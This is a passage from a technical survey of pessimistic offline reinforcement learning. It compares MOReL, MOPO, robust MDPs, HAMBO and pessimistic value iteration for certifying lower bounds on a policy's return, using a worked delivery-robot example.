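The factor of 2 arises because the model may already underestimate the return of $\pi$ before the penalty lowers the estimate further. For the behaviour policy, $\epsilon_u$ should be small because the model was trained on that policy's data, so the new policy should perform about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

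### One example by both methods

Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma=0.9$, so the return lies between 0 and 10. The usual route gives a reward of 0.6 and brings the robot back to the start, and the log has enough data on this route that the model predicts it exactly. The robot has never taken the shortcut. We assume we know the shortcut's reward, which is 0.9, but not where the robot ends up afterwards. The model predicts that the robot returns to the start.

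If a policy takes the shortcut on 1% of trips, its average reward per trip in the plain model is $0.99\times0.6+0.01\times0.9=0.603$, and its return is ten times that, 6.03.

In MOReL's model, the shortcut is an unknown pair. The robot collects the 0.9 and then goes to HALT, which pays 0 forever because 0 is the lowest reward here. The return $J$ therefore satisfies

$$J=0.99\,(0.6+0.9J)+0.01\times0.9,$$

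which gives $J=0.603/0.109\approx5.53$. There is nothing further to deduct, since the model is exact at known pairs and the start is certain.

For MOPO, the evaluator knows nothing about the next state after the shortcut, so $u=1$. The range of the value function is 10, which makes $\lambda=9$, and the shortcut's reward becomes $0.9-9=-8.1$. The average reward per trip falls to 0.513 and the return to 5.13. The same calculations for other policies give:

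| Share of trips by the shortcut | Plain model | Halting (MOReL) | Penalty (MOPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1% | 6.03 | 5.53 | 5.13 |
| 10% | 6.30 | 3.32 | −2.70 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 0.90 | −81.00 |

No method could certify higher bounds from this log than those in the halting column. The log doesn't rule out that the shortcut ends in a ditch, where the robot would earn nothing for the rest of the run. If it does, the true returns equal the halting bounds, and any higher bound would be wrong.

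The penalty results are also valid but much lower, and for a policy that always takes the shortcut the result is far below the trivial bound of 0. The model applies the penalty repeatedly for a loss that can occur only once. A single penalty of 9 covers the loss of the best possible future, which is worth 10 and is one step away. In the real world, a robot that falls into the ditch cannot take the shortcut again. But the penalised model sends the robot back to the start, where it takes the shortcut again and incurs another penalty of 9. The penalties add up to 90, although the return can never exceed 10. The first lowers the predicted return from 9 to 0, and the rest lower it to −81.

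For the policy that takes the shortcut on 1% of trips, repeated charges account for only about 0.07 of the 0.40 difference between the two methods. The rest arises because the charge is too large. The penalty is set as if the robot loses a future worth 10, but this policy's future is worth only about 6. Charging this policy's worst-case loss, $0.9\times5.53\approx4.98$, would give exactly 5.53 again. An evaluator using MOPO can't do this directly, because 5.53 is the value the evaluator is trying to calculate.

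An excessive penalty does more harm in training than in evaluation, where the evaluator can report the trivial bound if the penalised return falls below it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty exceeds the highest possible reward when $u$ is above $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 0.11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.0101 at $\gamma=0.99$. Angelotti and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all true rewards are positive and all penalised rewards are negative. The bound then always holds but is useless, and the policy that maximises it may be no better than chance.

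Both methods also pass over a better policy if the model is right. The shortcut then leads back to the start, and always taking it earns 9, but both pessimistic models still give a higher value to the usual route, which earns 6. Neither method can identify the better policy until someone tries the shortcut and logs what happens.

### Partial knowledge and a combination of the two

The comparison changes if the log has enough data on the shortcut for the evaluator to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 there. MOPO's penalty then falls to 0.45. The policy that takes the shortcut on 1% of trips gets 5.985, and the one that always takes it gets 4.5.

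In MOReL, the result depends on the evaluator's choice of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 0.05, the shortcut is still unknown. The policy that takes it on 1% of trips gets 5.53 and the one that always takes it gets 0.9, as before. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the shortcut becomes known, but the theorem's deduction treats every known pair as if it had an error of 0.05. With rewards between 0 and 1, the deduction is $0.9\times0.05/0.1^2=4.5$. The policy that always takes the shortcut again gets 4.5, but the other drops to 1.53, even though the model perfectly predicts the route it follows on 99% of trips.

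MOPO's penalty is therefore better suited to small errors that vary across states, and halting is better suited to regions where nothing is known. Yu and colleagues also point out that the penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states without ending the run.

An evaluator can combine the two by applying a penalty at known pairs and halting at unknown ones. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that is proportional to an uncertainty estimate inside a trusted region and equals the largest possible value outside it. The simulated run stops as soon as it leaves the region, so the full penalty applies at most once per run. The method still needs an error bound, because the penalty inside the region has to be at least as large as the real error.

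### MOReL's predicted and true returns in training

Kidambi and colleagues compared the return in the pessimistic model with the true return on four simulated locomotion tasks: a hopping robot, a walking robot, a running cheetah and a four-legged "ant". For each task, they partly trained a policy and logged a million steps of its behaviour. They then trained a new policy entirely in the pessimistic model and tracked its return in that model and in the original simulator, which served as the real environment.

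The return in the pessimistic model stayed close to the true return and never substantially exceeded it. The policies also became much better than the one that collected the data. The hopping robot's return rose from about 1,200 to about 3,640, and the cheetah's from about 4,200 to about 6,030. Without pessimism, training in the learned model often produced good policies too, but on three of the four tasks their true performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates.

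This is encouraging because if the pessimistic model had contained errors that the optimiser could exploit, the gap between predicted and true return should have grown during training. But it is early evidence and not a test of validity, for several reasons.

The phrase "never substantially exceeded" allows for some excess, and the comparison has no stated confidence level. Kidambi and colleagues also set the method's parameters partly from runs in the real environment. They could not measure the model's error directly, so they used the disagreement among four neural networks as a stand-in and tuned the threshold above which a pair counts as unknown. An evaluator who has only the log can't choose the threshold this way. The same problem applies to the temperature that Ha and Schmidhuber set for their video game experiment.

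The practical version also handles HALT differently from the theory. It ends the run at an unknown pair and gives a single negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the data minus a tuned amount (50 for the hopping robot). Whether this is pessimistic enough depends on how much the policy could still lose. If the lowest possible reward were −1 and 400 steps remained, the worst outcome would be −400, well below the single reward of −51.

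Finally, the theorem doesn't explain the result. The simulators are deterministic, while the learned models predict a bell-shaped distribution around the next state, so the total variation distance between the two is 1 however close the prediction is. Strictly speaking, no pair in these tasks is known for any $\alpha$ below 1, and the guaranteed bound is vacuous. The close match is probably due more to the smoothness of the tasks and the tuned threshold.

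### MOPO in practice

MOPO's implementation departs from its theory in similar ways. Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest spread that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state. They acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose $\lambda$. The simulated runs begin at logged states and last only a few steps, so training does not produce the full-episode return that the proof is about, and an evaluator would have to compute it separately. Angelotti and colleagues point out that MOPO needs these short runs to work well, although the bound should hold for runs of any length. They suspect that the theory neglects a shift in the distribution of states.

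The penalty clearly helps when a task requires behaviour that the data doesn't contain. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the data showed a cheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. The average return was about 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, though the returns without it varied enormously between repetitions. On a standard task with more varied data, the penalty made almost no difference to the average (6,406 against 6,409). A policy can perform well even if its penalised return isn't a valid bound, so these figures don't show whether the bounds were valid.

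Choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ by hand lets the user control the degree of caution but doesn't guarantee that the predicted return lies below the true one. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced MOPO-style training for a four-legged robot and found that a higher $\lambda$ narrowed the gap between the reward in the learned model and the reward in a simulator, but also lowered the reward in the model. Even when the gap is small, the predicted return can exceed the true one.

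### What later methods changed

Several later methods penalise unfamiliar actions directly instead of estimating the model's error. *CROP* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this while training the reward model. It minimises the usual squared error plus $\beta$ times the average reward that the model predicts for random actions. The squared error keeps predicted rewards close to the true ones for actions in the data, but it does not constrain predictions for other actions, so the added term pushes those down. By the paper's formula, the deduction is inversely proportional to how often the behaviour policy took the action.

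Li and colleagues prove that the resulting value estimates are too low on average if $\beta$ is large enough. They admit that subtracting a large constant from any estimate would achieve this too, so they also prove that rarer actions get larger deductions. But they tuned $\beta$ for each dataset, between 0.001 and 0.05, with no guarantee that these values are large enough for the proof to apply.

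In the robot example, the method can fail to give a lower bound. With $\beta=0.05$, the formula lowers the reward of the usual route from 0.6 to 0.575. Even if the predicted reward of the shortcut falls to 0, the model predicts a return of about 5.69 for the policy that takes the shortcut on 1% of trips, because it still sends the robot back to the start. If the shortcut really ends in a ditch, the true return is 5.53. The prediction is too high because lowering the reward of one step doesn't account for everything that may be lost after it. The method is still competitive for training policies. On 12 standard datasets it scored 78.6 on average, against 68.9 for COMBO, which lowers the value estimates instead.

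*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) applies a related idea to patients being weaned off heart-support machines. It estimates how densely the data cover each combination of state and action and penalises those in sparse regions. In dense regions, the same term becomes a bonus, which can raise the predicted return above that of the plain model. The paper proves a conservative bound on the value of any policy, but the bound includes a separate term for the remaining error in the learned dynamics. A certificate would still need a limit on that error, because low density means that the model had little data to learn from but doesn't measure how wrong the model is.

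Some methods drop penalties altogether, such as the one in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). Without some form of pessimism, the predicted return is no longer designed to be a lower bound. The paper also describes the penalty as a soft version of a problem in which the policy has to do well under the worst dynamics from a plausible set. In the hard version, an adversary picks those dynamics, and the size of the loss depends on where they lead the policy.

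## Models in which an adversary chooses among plausible dynamics

A penalty on each uncertain transition ignores where that transition could lead. The alternative is to report the policy's lowest return across all the dynamics that the data leave plausible. Researchers describe this as a game in which an adversary picks the dynamics after the evaluator has fixed the policy. "Adversary" is a name for the minimisation and doesn't imply that the real environment is hostile.

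### One set of models for every policy

Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of plausible dynamics and $J(\pi,P)$ the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. If $\mathcal P$ contains the true dynamics with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,P)\ \le\ J(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

If the set of plausible dynamics contains the true dynamics, a policy's lowest return over the set can't exceed its true return. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) states the principle in this form. As with MOReL and MOPO, the bound still holds for a policy that an optimiser picked for its high worst-case return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), leaves the proof of this last point as an exercise.

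The policy has to stay the same while the dynamics vary, as it does in the certificates of Zhu and colleagues. A policy that plans with a learned model must use that same model under every candidate $P$. Replanning for each candidate would give the policy knowledge of the true dynamics that it won't have after deployment.

MOReL's treatment of unknown state-action pairs is a special case in which the set of plausible dynamics contains every possible distribution of the next state, and the worst choice is a state that gives the lowest reward forever. The adversarial approach differs from MOReL's where something is known about the next state. Guo and colleagues object to penalties and halting because a transition can be uncertain without affecting the policy's return. The model may not determine which of several next states will follow, but if the run continues in much the same way from all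 of them, the policy loses nothing. Minimising over dynamics then deducts nothing, while a penalty based on the size of the uncertainty still applies in full.

### Worst-case value iteration

A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition models instead of one. In an interval Markov decision process, lower and upper limits on each transition probability define the set, and the interval can be wider for transitions with fewer observations.

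Suppose a delivery robot's next state is "on time", "delayed" or "broken down", and the expected remaining returns from these states are 10, 6 and 0. The estimated probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, each with a margin of 0.02. To find the worst case, the adversary first sets every probability to its lower limit: 0.88, 0.06 and 0. It then distributes the missing 0.06 to the worst states first. The breakdown gets 0.04, its upper limit, and the delay gets the other 0.02. The expected remaining return falls from 9.48 to 9.28.

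The remaining returns in this calculation depend on the adversary's later choices, so the evaluator has to solve for all states together. The worst-case value function satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{P}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where the minimum runs over the plausible transitions out of state $s$. Worst-case value iteration starts from any guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side again and again. Grand-Clément shows that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 can take 917 sweeps.

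Every sweep requires a minimisation for each state. With intervals, or with a limit on total variation for each state and action, this takes little more than sorting the next states by value. For more complicated sets it can be slow, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that a single sweep can take too much computation to be practical.

### The shortcut example with an adversary

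The robot from the earlier example receives a reward of 0.6 per trip on its usual route and uses the untried shortcut, which gives 0.9, on 1% of trips, with $\gamma=0.9$. This time, the model may misplace up to 1% of the probability on the usual route, and the log still contains nothing about where the shortcut leads.

The worst plausible dynamics send the robot into permanent failure after every shortcut and after 1% of ordinary trips. The return then satisfies

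$$J=0.99\,(0.6+0.9\times0.99\,J)+0.01\times0.9,$$

which gives $J\approx5.11$. MOReL's method starts from the halting value of 5.53 and subtracts the general deduction for an error of 0.01, which is 0.9, so it certifies only 4.63. Even with the smallest general deduction that is valid for all policies, 0.83, the result is 4.71.

The general deduction is larger because, like MOPO's penalty, it is calculated as if every failure lost the highest possible future return. As with the earlier halting bounds, no method could certify more than 5.11 from the same data and assumptions.

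Solving the minimisation isn't always worth the effort. Zhu and colleagues' rule for accepting a new policy uses the general deduction instead of a minimum over plausible worlds. The resulting bound is looser, but once they have the error limit, they can apply it to any number of comparisons with almost no extra computation.

### Choosing separately in each state

Value iteration works because the adversary's choice of transition probabilities in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. A set of plausible dynamics with this property is called rectangular. In the narrower version, (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary also chooses separately for each action. Under s-rectangularity, the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state may constrain each other.

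Without rectangularity, finding the worst case can be extremely hard even for a single fixed policy. Grand-Clément's proof uses a road network in which the states are towns, there is only one action, and only the starting town pays a reward. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities into each town must add up to 1, as those out of it do. This condition links the choices in all towns and limits the average time to get back to the start to the number of towns. The policy's return is as low as this limit allows only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this kind of hardness as the reason researchers commonly assume rectangularity.

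An evaluator can compute a valid lower bound even if the set of plausible dynamics isn't rectangular. The evaluator can enlarge the set until it is rectangular by allowing every combination of the transitions that occur in it. The enlarged set still contains the true dynamics, so the bound remains valid, but it becomes looser because the adversary can now use combinations that don't occur together in any of the original dynamics.

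Suppose the robot crosses two bridges, and the wind blows from the left with the same unknown probability $p$ on both, between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot earns 1 on the first bridge if the wind comes from the left, and 1 on the second if it comes from the right. The expected total is $p+(1-p)=1$ for every $p$. A rectangular adversary sets $p$ to 0.4 on the first bridge and 0.6 on the second, which gives a bound of 0.8. This is a fifth below the expected return, although the uncertainty about the wind doesn't affect that return. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* that rectangular sets can be overly conservative in high-dimensional problems for this reason.

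If the policy depends only on the current state, the bound from the enlarged set also holds when the dynamics drift during the run, provided that they stay inside the set at every step. This is because the set is rectangular, so an adversary gains nothing by changing its choices over time.

Some less wasteful sets, called r-rectangular, also allow a state-by-state calculation, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). In these sets, the transitions everywhere are known mixtures of a limited number of unknown distributions, and the adversary chooses each of those distributions once. An evaluator can therefore express that several states share the same unknown cause, but only if the mixture weights are known.

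### HAMBO: steering within error margins

Most physical systems have continuous states, so an evaluator can't list and sort the possible next states. Rothfuss and colleagues developed HAMBO (hallucinated adversarial model-based off-policy evaluation) for such systems. It is the method that identified the unsafe path in PointSafety.

They assume that the next state is an unknown function of state and action plus random noise, $s'=f(s,a)+\varepsilon$. The learned model provides a mean prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$ for each coordinate of the next state. In a calibrated model, $f$ lies within $\beta\sigma$ of $\mu$ in every coordinate, where the factor $\beta$ depends on $\delta$. The adversary is a function $\eta(s,a)$ with values between −1 and 1, and it moves the prediction within the margin:

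$$s'=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\eta(s,a)\,\sigma(s,a)+\varepsilon .$$

The certified value is the policy's lowest return over all such functions.

If a model of the house predicts 20.0 degrees with a margin of 0.1, the adversary can choose any expected temperature from 19.9 to 20.1. The controller then reacts to the chosen temperature, perhaps by heating more, and the adversary chooses again at the next step. Small shifts can add up over a day, but only to the extent that the controller fails to correct them. Because the margins are in degrees, the method also remains useful for nearly deterministic systems, where total variation is useless.

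Rothfuss and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 states that this value is at most $J(\pi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the model is calibrated, $\eta$ can be set to the true value minus the mean, divided by the margin, which makes each prediction match the true function. The policy then earns its true return, so the minimum can't be higher. The proof doesn't require smoothness or data on the states that the policy visits. It takes the noise distribution as given, so a model that underestimates harmful noise could produce a value that is too high even with correct margins.

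Their Theorem 3.5 limits how loose the bound can be. It requires the dynamics, reward, margins and policy to be Lipschitz continuous. With $T$ for the horizon and $d$ for the number of state coordinates, the gap between the true return and the certified value is at most

$$\bar L_r\,(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta\,T^2\,\big(1+\bar L_f+(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta\,\bar L_\sigma\big)^{T-1}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma(s,a)\| .$$

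Here $\bar L_r$, $\bar L_f$ and $\bar L_\sigma$ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, dynamics and margins, each multiplied by 1 plus the policy's Lipschitz constant. The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment.

The horizon appears as an exponent. If differences between states neither grow nor shrink and the margins are the same everywhere, the number in the large brackets is at least 2. At 100 steps, the last factor before the expectation is then at least $2^{99}$, or about $6\times10^{29}$. The theorem therefore gives no useful figure for how loose a long-horizon certificate is. It does show that the gap closes if the margins shrink fast enough in the states the policy visits. For Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that supply both a mean and a standard deviation, Rothfuss and colleagues prove that the certified value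 converges to the true return as data accumulate, provided the system is sufficiently smooth and the log covers everything the policy does.

### Three adversaries for neural networks

For larger problems, Rothfuss and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with $K$ neural networks trained on the same log. The networks' disagreement supplies the margins, which the researchers rescale on held-out data. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee calibration in the sense of the proposition. They construct three adversaries from the networks:

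- The continuous adversary moves the average prediction within the margins, as in the theory. It is itself a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning with the negative of the policy's return as its reward.
- The per-step adversary picks one of the $K$ networks at every step to predict the next state. It also requires training.
- The per-episode adversary has to use the same network for the whole episode. No training is necessary, because the evaluator can simulate the policy in each network and take the lowest of the $K$ average returns.

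The per-step adversary can choose the same network at every step, as the per-episode adversary does, so its minimum is at least as low. Proposition 3.2 applies to neither adversary, because the true dynamics may differ from all $K$ networks in every state, and choosing among the networks can't correct an error they all share.

### The experiments of 2023

Rothfuss and colleagues first checked convergence with Gaussian processes on two 100-step tasks, a point moving in a plane and a pendulum. On the first task, the certified value was far too low with fewer than about 150 logged transitions, because the margins were wide enough for the adversary to push the point out of the region covered by data. The margins there were even wider. With several hundred transitions, the bound came close to the true return on both tasks.

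They then tested the neural-network versions on the three simulated control tasks with which they had shown that neutral models overestimate returns. Each result was an average over five random seeds:

| Task | Horizon when data size varied | Transitions in the log | Horizons when data size was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 10,000 to 1 million | 100, 200, 400 |
| Hopper | 200 | 10,000 to 1 million | 100, 200, 400 |
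| HalfCheetah | 100 | 100,000 to 4 million | 100, 150 |

All three adversaries gave values below the true return in every setting and seed, and the bounds generally tightened with more data. The per-episode adversary came closer to the true return than the per-step one. It gave the tightest bounds on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while the continuous adversary gave the tightest on the pendulum.

Longer horizons loosened the bounds, though much less than the exponential formula would allow. The exception was the pendulum at 400 steps. The researchers had scaled all results so that the true return was 1, but the per-step and per-episode adversaries gave values below the chart's lower limit of about −0.5, so those bounds were valid but of little use.

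Five seeds per setting are too few to verify a high confidence level. If a method's bound were invalid 10% of the time, all five independent trials would still succeed with probability 59%. The results across different tasks and data sizes add some support, but can't replace the missing guarantee of calibration. Rothfuss and colleagues evaluated policies they had trained in the simulator, so the tests don't show what happens when an optimiser searches for policies that the pessimistic model rates too highly.

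### When the adversary misses the minimum

The theorems assume that the evaluator finds the lowest return over the plausible dynamics. A trained adversary gives the return under one choice of dynamics, which is at least as high as that minimum and may be higher than the true return. Stopping the optimiser too early can therefore make the lower bound invalid, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it produces a worse policy.

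In the robot example with the 1% error, the true return may be 5.11. An adversary that finds the danger of the shortcut but misses the failures on the usual route reports 5.53, and one that finds nothing reports 6.03. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone which of them comes from a complete search.

One partial check compares the per-step and per-episode adversaries. The per-step minimum can't be higher than the per-episode minimum, so a trained per-step adversary with a higher value has missed its minimum. In Rothfuss and colleagues' tests, the per-step values were always lower. That is reassuring, but a per-step adversary can find a lower value than any single network gives and still be far from the worst combination. Training several adversaries and keeping the lowest result also helps, but each result is still at or above the minimum.

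Methods for training policies make further approximations. Lin and colleagues use a group of learned models and, at each update, take the one that predicts the lowest value for the next step. They describe this as a lightweight substitute for the full minimisation. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains the dynamics model itself to lower the policy's return. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the squared total variation between this adversarial model and the best fit, averaged over the logged data, must stay below a limit $\xi$.

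Unlike a limit in every state, an average constraint allows large changes at a few transitions. With $\xi=0.0001$, the adversary could shift 1% of the probability at every logged transition, or it could completely rewrite one logged transition in 10,000 and leave the rest alone. If the robot brakes at that transition, the loss may be severe. The minimum would still be a valid bound if the true dynamics were known to satisfy the constraint, but RAMBO's gradual training may not reach it.

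### Stopping on the safe side

With finitely many states and actions, the evaluator can arrange the calculation so that stopping early makes the result too low rather than too high. The right-hand side of the worst-case value equation never decreases if $V$ increases anywhere. If value iteration starts at or below the worst-case values, for instance at the lowest possible return, it therefore stays at or below them. The robot example shows the difference that the starting point makes:

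| Sweeps | Starting from 0 | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 9.42 |
| 10 | 3.66 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 4.70 | 5.51 |
| 50 | 5.10 | 5.12 |

Every number in the middle column is a valid lower bound for the policy. The numbers in the right-hand column are all above the minimum of 5.11, and the one after 10 sweeps is also above the plain model's prediction of 6.03. An evaluator who starts from above can still get a valid bound by subtracting the largest possible remaining error.

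It is less safe to extract the worst dynamics from an unfinished calculation and then simulate the policy in them. If the values are accurate to 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, Grand-Clément's error formula implies that the return under those dynamics may exceed the true minimum by up to 1.98.

Grand-Clément also gives an exact formulation as a convex programme, which maximises the values $V(s)$ while keeping each one no greater than the right-hand side of the worst-case equation for its state. Any values that meet this condition are lower bounds, even if they aren't the highest. If the solver runs out of time, we can therefore still use its current values, provided we check the condition in every state.

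Outside finite models, a dual formulation can play the same role. It searches for the highest provable bound instead of the worst case, so stopping early gives a looser bound but still a valid one. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) applies this approach to a different threat, an attacker who disturbs the states the policy observes. The method estimates one expectation from simulated runs, using the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the average so that sampling error doesn't raise the certificate. HAMBO has no comparable safeguard for its trained adversaries.

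### Quantiles instead of the minimum

A worst case over a fixed set can be stricter than the stated confidence requires. Suppose 100 versions of the world are equally plausible, and the set for 95% confidence leaves out five of them. The minimum over the set is the policy's sixth-lowest return if those five are the ones in which it does worst, but its lowest return if they are ones in which it does well. Guo and colleagues point out that the ideal set depends on the policy, whereas most methods fix the set in advance.

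A Bayesian evaluator can avoid this by using a posterior, a probability distribution over dynamics that combines prior beliefs with the data. The evaluator samples many dynamics from the posterior, computes the policy's return under each and reports the 5% quantile. Rothfuss and colleagues recommend using a quantile instead of the minimum for their per-episode adversary if there are more than about 20 networks.

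If the $K$ networks were independent draws from a correct posterior, the true return would be equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ returns. It would therefore lie below all the others with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 17% for five networks and 1% for 99. Networks trained on the same data only roughly approximate such draws, and the true return is more likely to fall below all of their returns if the networks tend to make the same mistakes.

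A quantile also gives a weaker guarantee than a minimum over a set. Its probability reflects the evaluator's beliefs, so if the prior is wrong, a "95%" bound can fail much more than 5% of the time in the real environment. Each quantile also covers only one policy. Two policies may fall short in different worlds, so the chance that at least one of their 95% bounds is wrong can be as high as 10%. With a correct prior and an exact posterior, choosing a policy after seeing the data does not invalidate its bound. But with a limited number of posterior draws, a search over many policies will favour those whose bad worlds happen not to be in the sample.

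Guo and colleagues apply the idea to each step instead of to whole worlds. Their method draws $N$ candidate transitions from the posterior and uses the one with the $k$-th lowest expected future return. The predicted return falls as $N$ grows and rises with $k$. With $N=k=1$ the method is an ordinary neutral simulation, and for very large $N$, with $k$ a fixed fraction of $N$, it becomes a robust decision process. They call the result a soft percentile. The user can control the degree of pessimism more finely, but $N$ and $k$ don't correspond to a stated confidence that the true return is higher than predicted.

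*Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations from the posterior mean of the value function. For 95% confidence in a single value, $\beta=1.64$ is enough if the posterior is normal, but $\beta$ may need to be as high as 4.36 if its shape is unknown. Chatterjee claims a high-probability lower bound for finite problems. In practice the method approximates the posterior, and if the approximation is too narrow, the method subtracts too little.

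## Lower bounds from pessimistic value functions

An evaluator can also make the estimate of future return pessimistic instead of the dynamics. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of a run that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. Its average over the first state and the policy's first action is the performance $J(\pi)$. If a learned function's average over the same distribution is at most that of $Q^\pi$, it is a lower bound on $J(\pi)$ that the evaluator can compute without simulating any episodes.

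$Q^\pi$ is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation in every state and for every action,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[Q(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $Q(s',\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the policy's actions. Computing the right-hand side from a current estimate is called a backup. Fitted-Q evaluation, which Jiang and Xie describe as the prototype of many popular methods, performs backups on the logged transitions and fits a function to the results by regression, again and again. It never estimates the probabilities of next states. If the function is a table with a free entry for every state and action, the result equals the policy's return in a model built from the recorded frequencies. The two approaches differ in large problems, where the function has to generalise to states that the log doesn't contain.

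An ordinary fit may be too high, just like the prediction of a neutral model. There are three main ways to push it down.

### Subtracting an uncertainty term at each backup

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, propose pessimistic value iteration for a fixed horizon of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the end of the episode, where the remaining return $\hat V_{H+1}$ is 0. For each step $h$ from $H$ down to 1, it does the following:

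1. Estimate from the data the expected reward plus the expected value of $\hat V_{h+1}$ at the next state. Call the estimate $\hat B_h\hat V_{h+1}$ and the true quantity $B_h\hat V_{h+1}$.
2. Subtract an uncertainty term $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. Raise negative results to 0 and cut results above the highest possible remaining return. This gives $\hat Q_h$.
4. Average $\hat Q_h$ over the policy's actions to get $\hat V_h$. To train a policy, choose the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$.

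The uncertainty term has to be at least as large as the estimation error for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The lower bound then follows by backward induction. Suppose that $\hat V_{h+1}$ lies at or below the true value $V^\pi_{h+1}$ everywhere, as it does at the end of the episode, where both are 0. Before the adjustment in the third step,

$$\hat B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\Gamma_h\ \le\ B_h\hat V_{h+1}\ \le\ B_hV^\pi_{h+1}\ =\ Q^\pi_h .$$

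The first inequality holds because $\Gamma_h$ covers the estimation error, and the second because a lower future value can't raise the expected total. After the adjustment, $\hat V_h$ is still at or below the true value, because the true value is never negative. The same argument then applies to each earlier step, back to the first. At the first step, the gap between the true value and the lower bound is at most twice the sum of the uncertainty terms along the policy's trajectory in the real environment.

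The bound also holds for a policy that the method chose from the same data. Unpenalised estimates can be too high on average for the chosen policy, even if each estimate is right on average before the choice. Suppose 20 actions all have a true mean reward of 0, and the log contains one observation of each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.87 on average. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the choice and the error depend on the same data.

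Value iteration also avoids MOPO's excessive charge in the delivery robot example, because the next step's pessimistic value is already available at each backup. For a policy that takes the untried shortcut on 1% of trips, the evaluator can subtract exactly that value after the shortcut, which gives 5.53, the same as halting. A cruder term that also wipes out the shortcut's known reward gives 5.45. (With discounting, the evaluator repeats the backups from a starting value of 0, and the same induction applies.)

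The difficulty is to find a valid $\Gamma$ that is small enough. For a finite table with $d$ state-action pairs and $K$ episodes, the formula of Jin and colleagues amounts to

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\frac{c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}},$$

where $N_h$ counts the visits at step $h$, and $c$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If $d$ is 1,000, $H$ is 96 and $c$ is 1, a pair with 10,000 visits gets a term of at least 960, ten times the largest possible return. The formula shows how the error shrinks with data, but an evaluator needs sharper limits for a useful certificate.

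It is this large partly because $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the data, so an ordinary confidence interval for a fixed function doesn't apply. Jin and colleagues therefore use an interval that holds for every function the method might produce. They also give a version that uses a separate share of the episodes for each step, which replaces $d$ by $\sqrt d$ but leaves each step with only $K/H$ episodes.

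### The lowest value that fits the Bellman equation

Pessimistic value iteration lowers the value separately for every state and action, much as an adversary would when choosing dynamics from a rectangular set. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for a single function that fits all the data and has the lowest value at the start.

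The evaluator begins with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions, for example all the functions that a certain neural network can represent. For each candidate $f$, the evaluator compares $f(s,a)$ with $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ on every logged transition and averages the squared differences. Even the true value function doesn't get an average of 0, because the next state is random. The evaluator therefore subtracts the smallest average that any function in the class achieves against the same targets. The remainder, $\mathcal E(f,\pi)$, estimates how badly $f$ violates the Bellman equation. The certified value is

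$$b(\pi)=\min\{f(s_0,\pi)\,:\,f\in\mathcal F,\ \mathcal E(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state. Xie and colleagues set the threshold to

$$\varepsilon=\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}.$$

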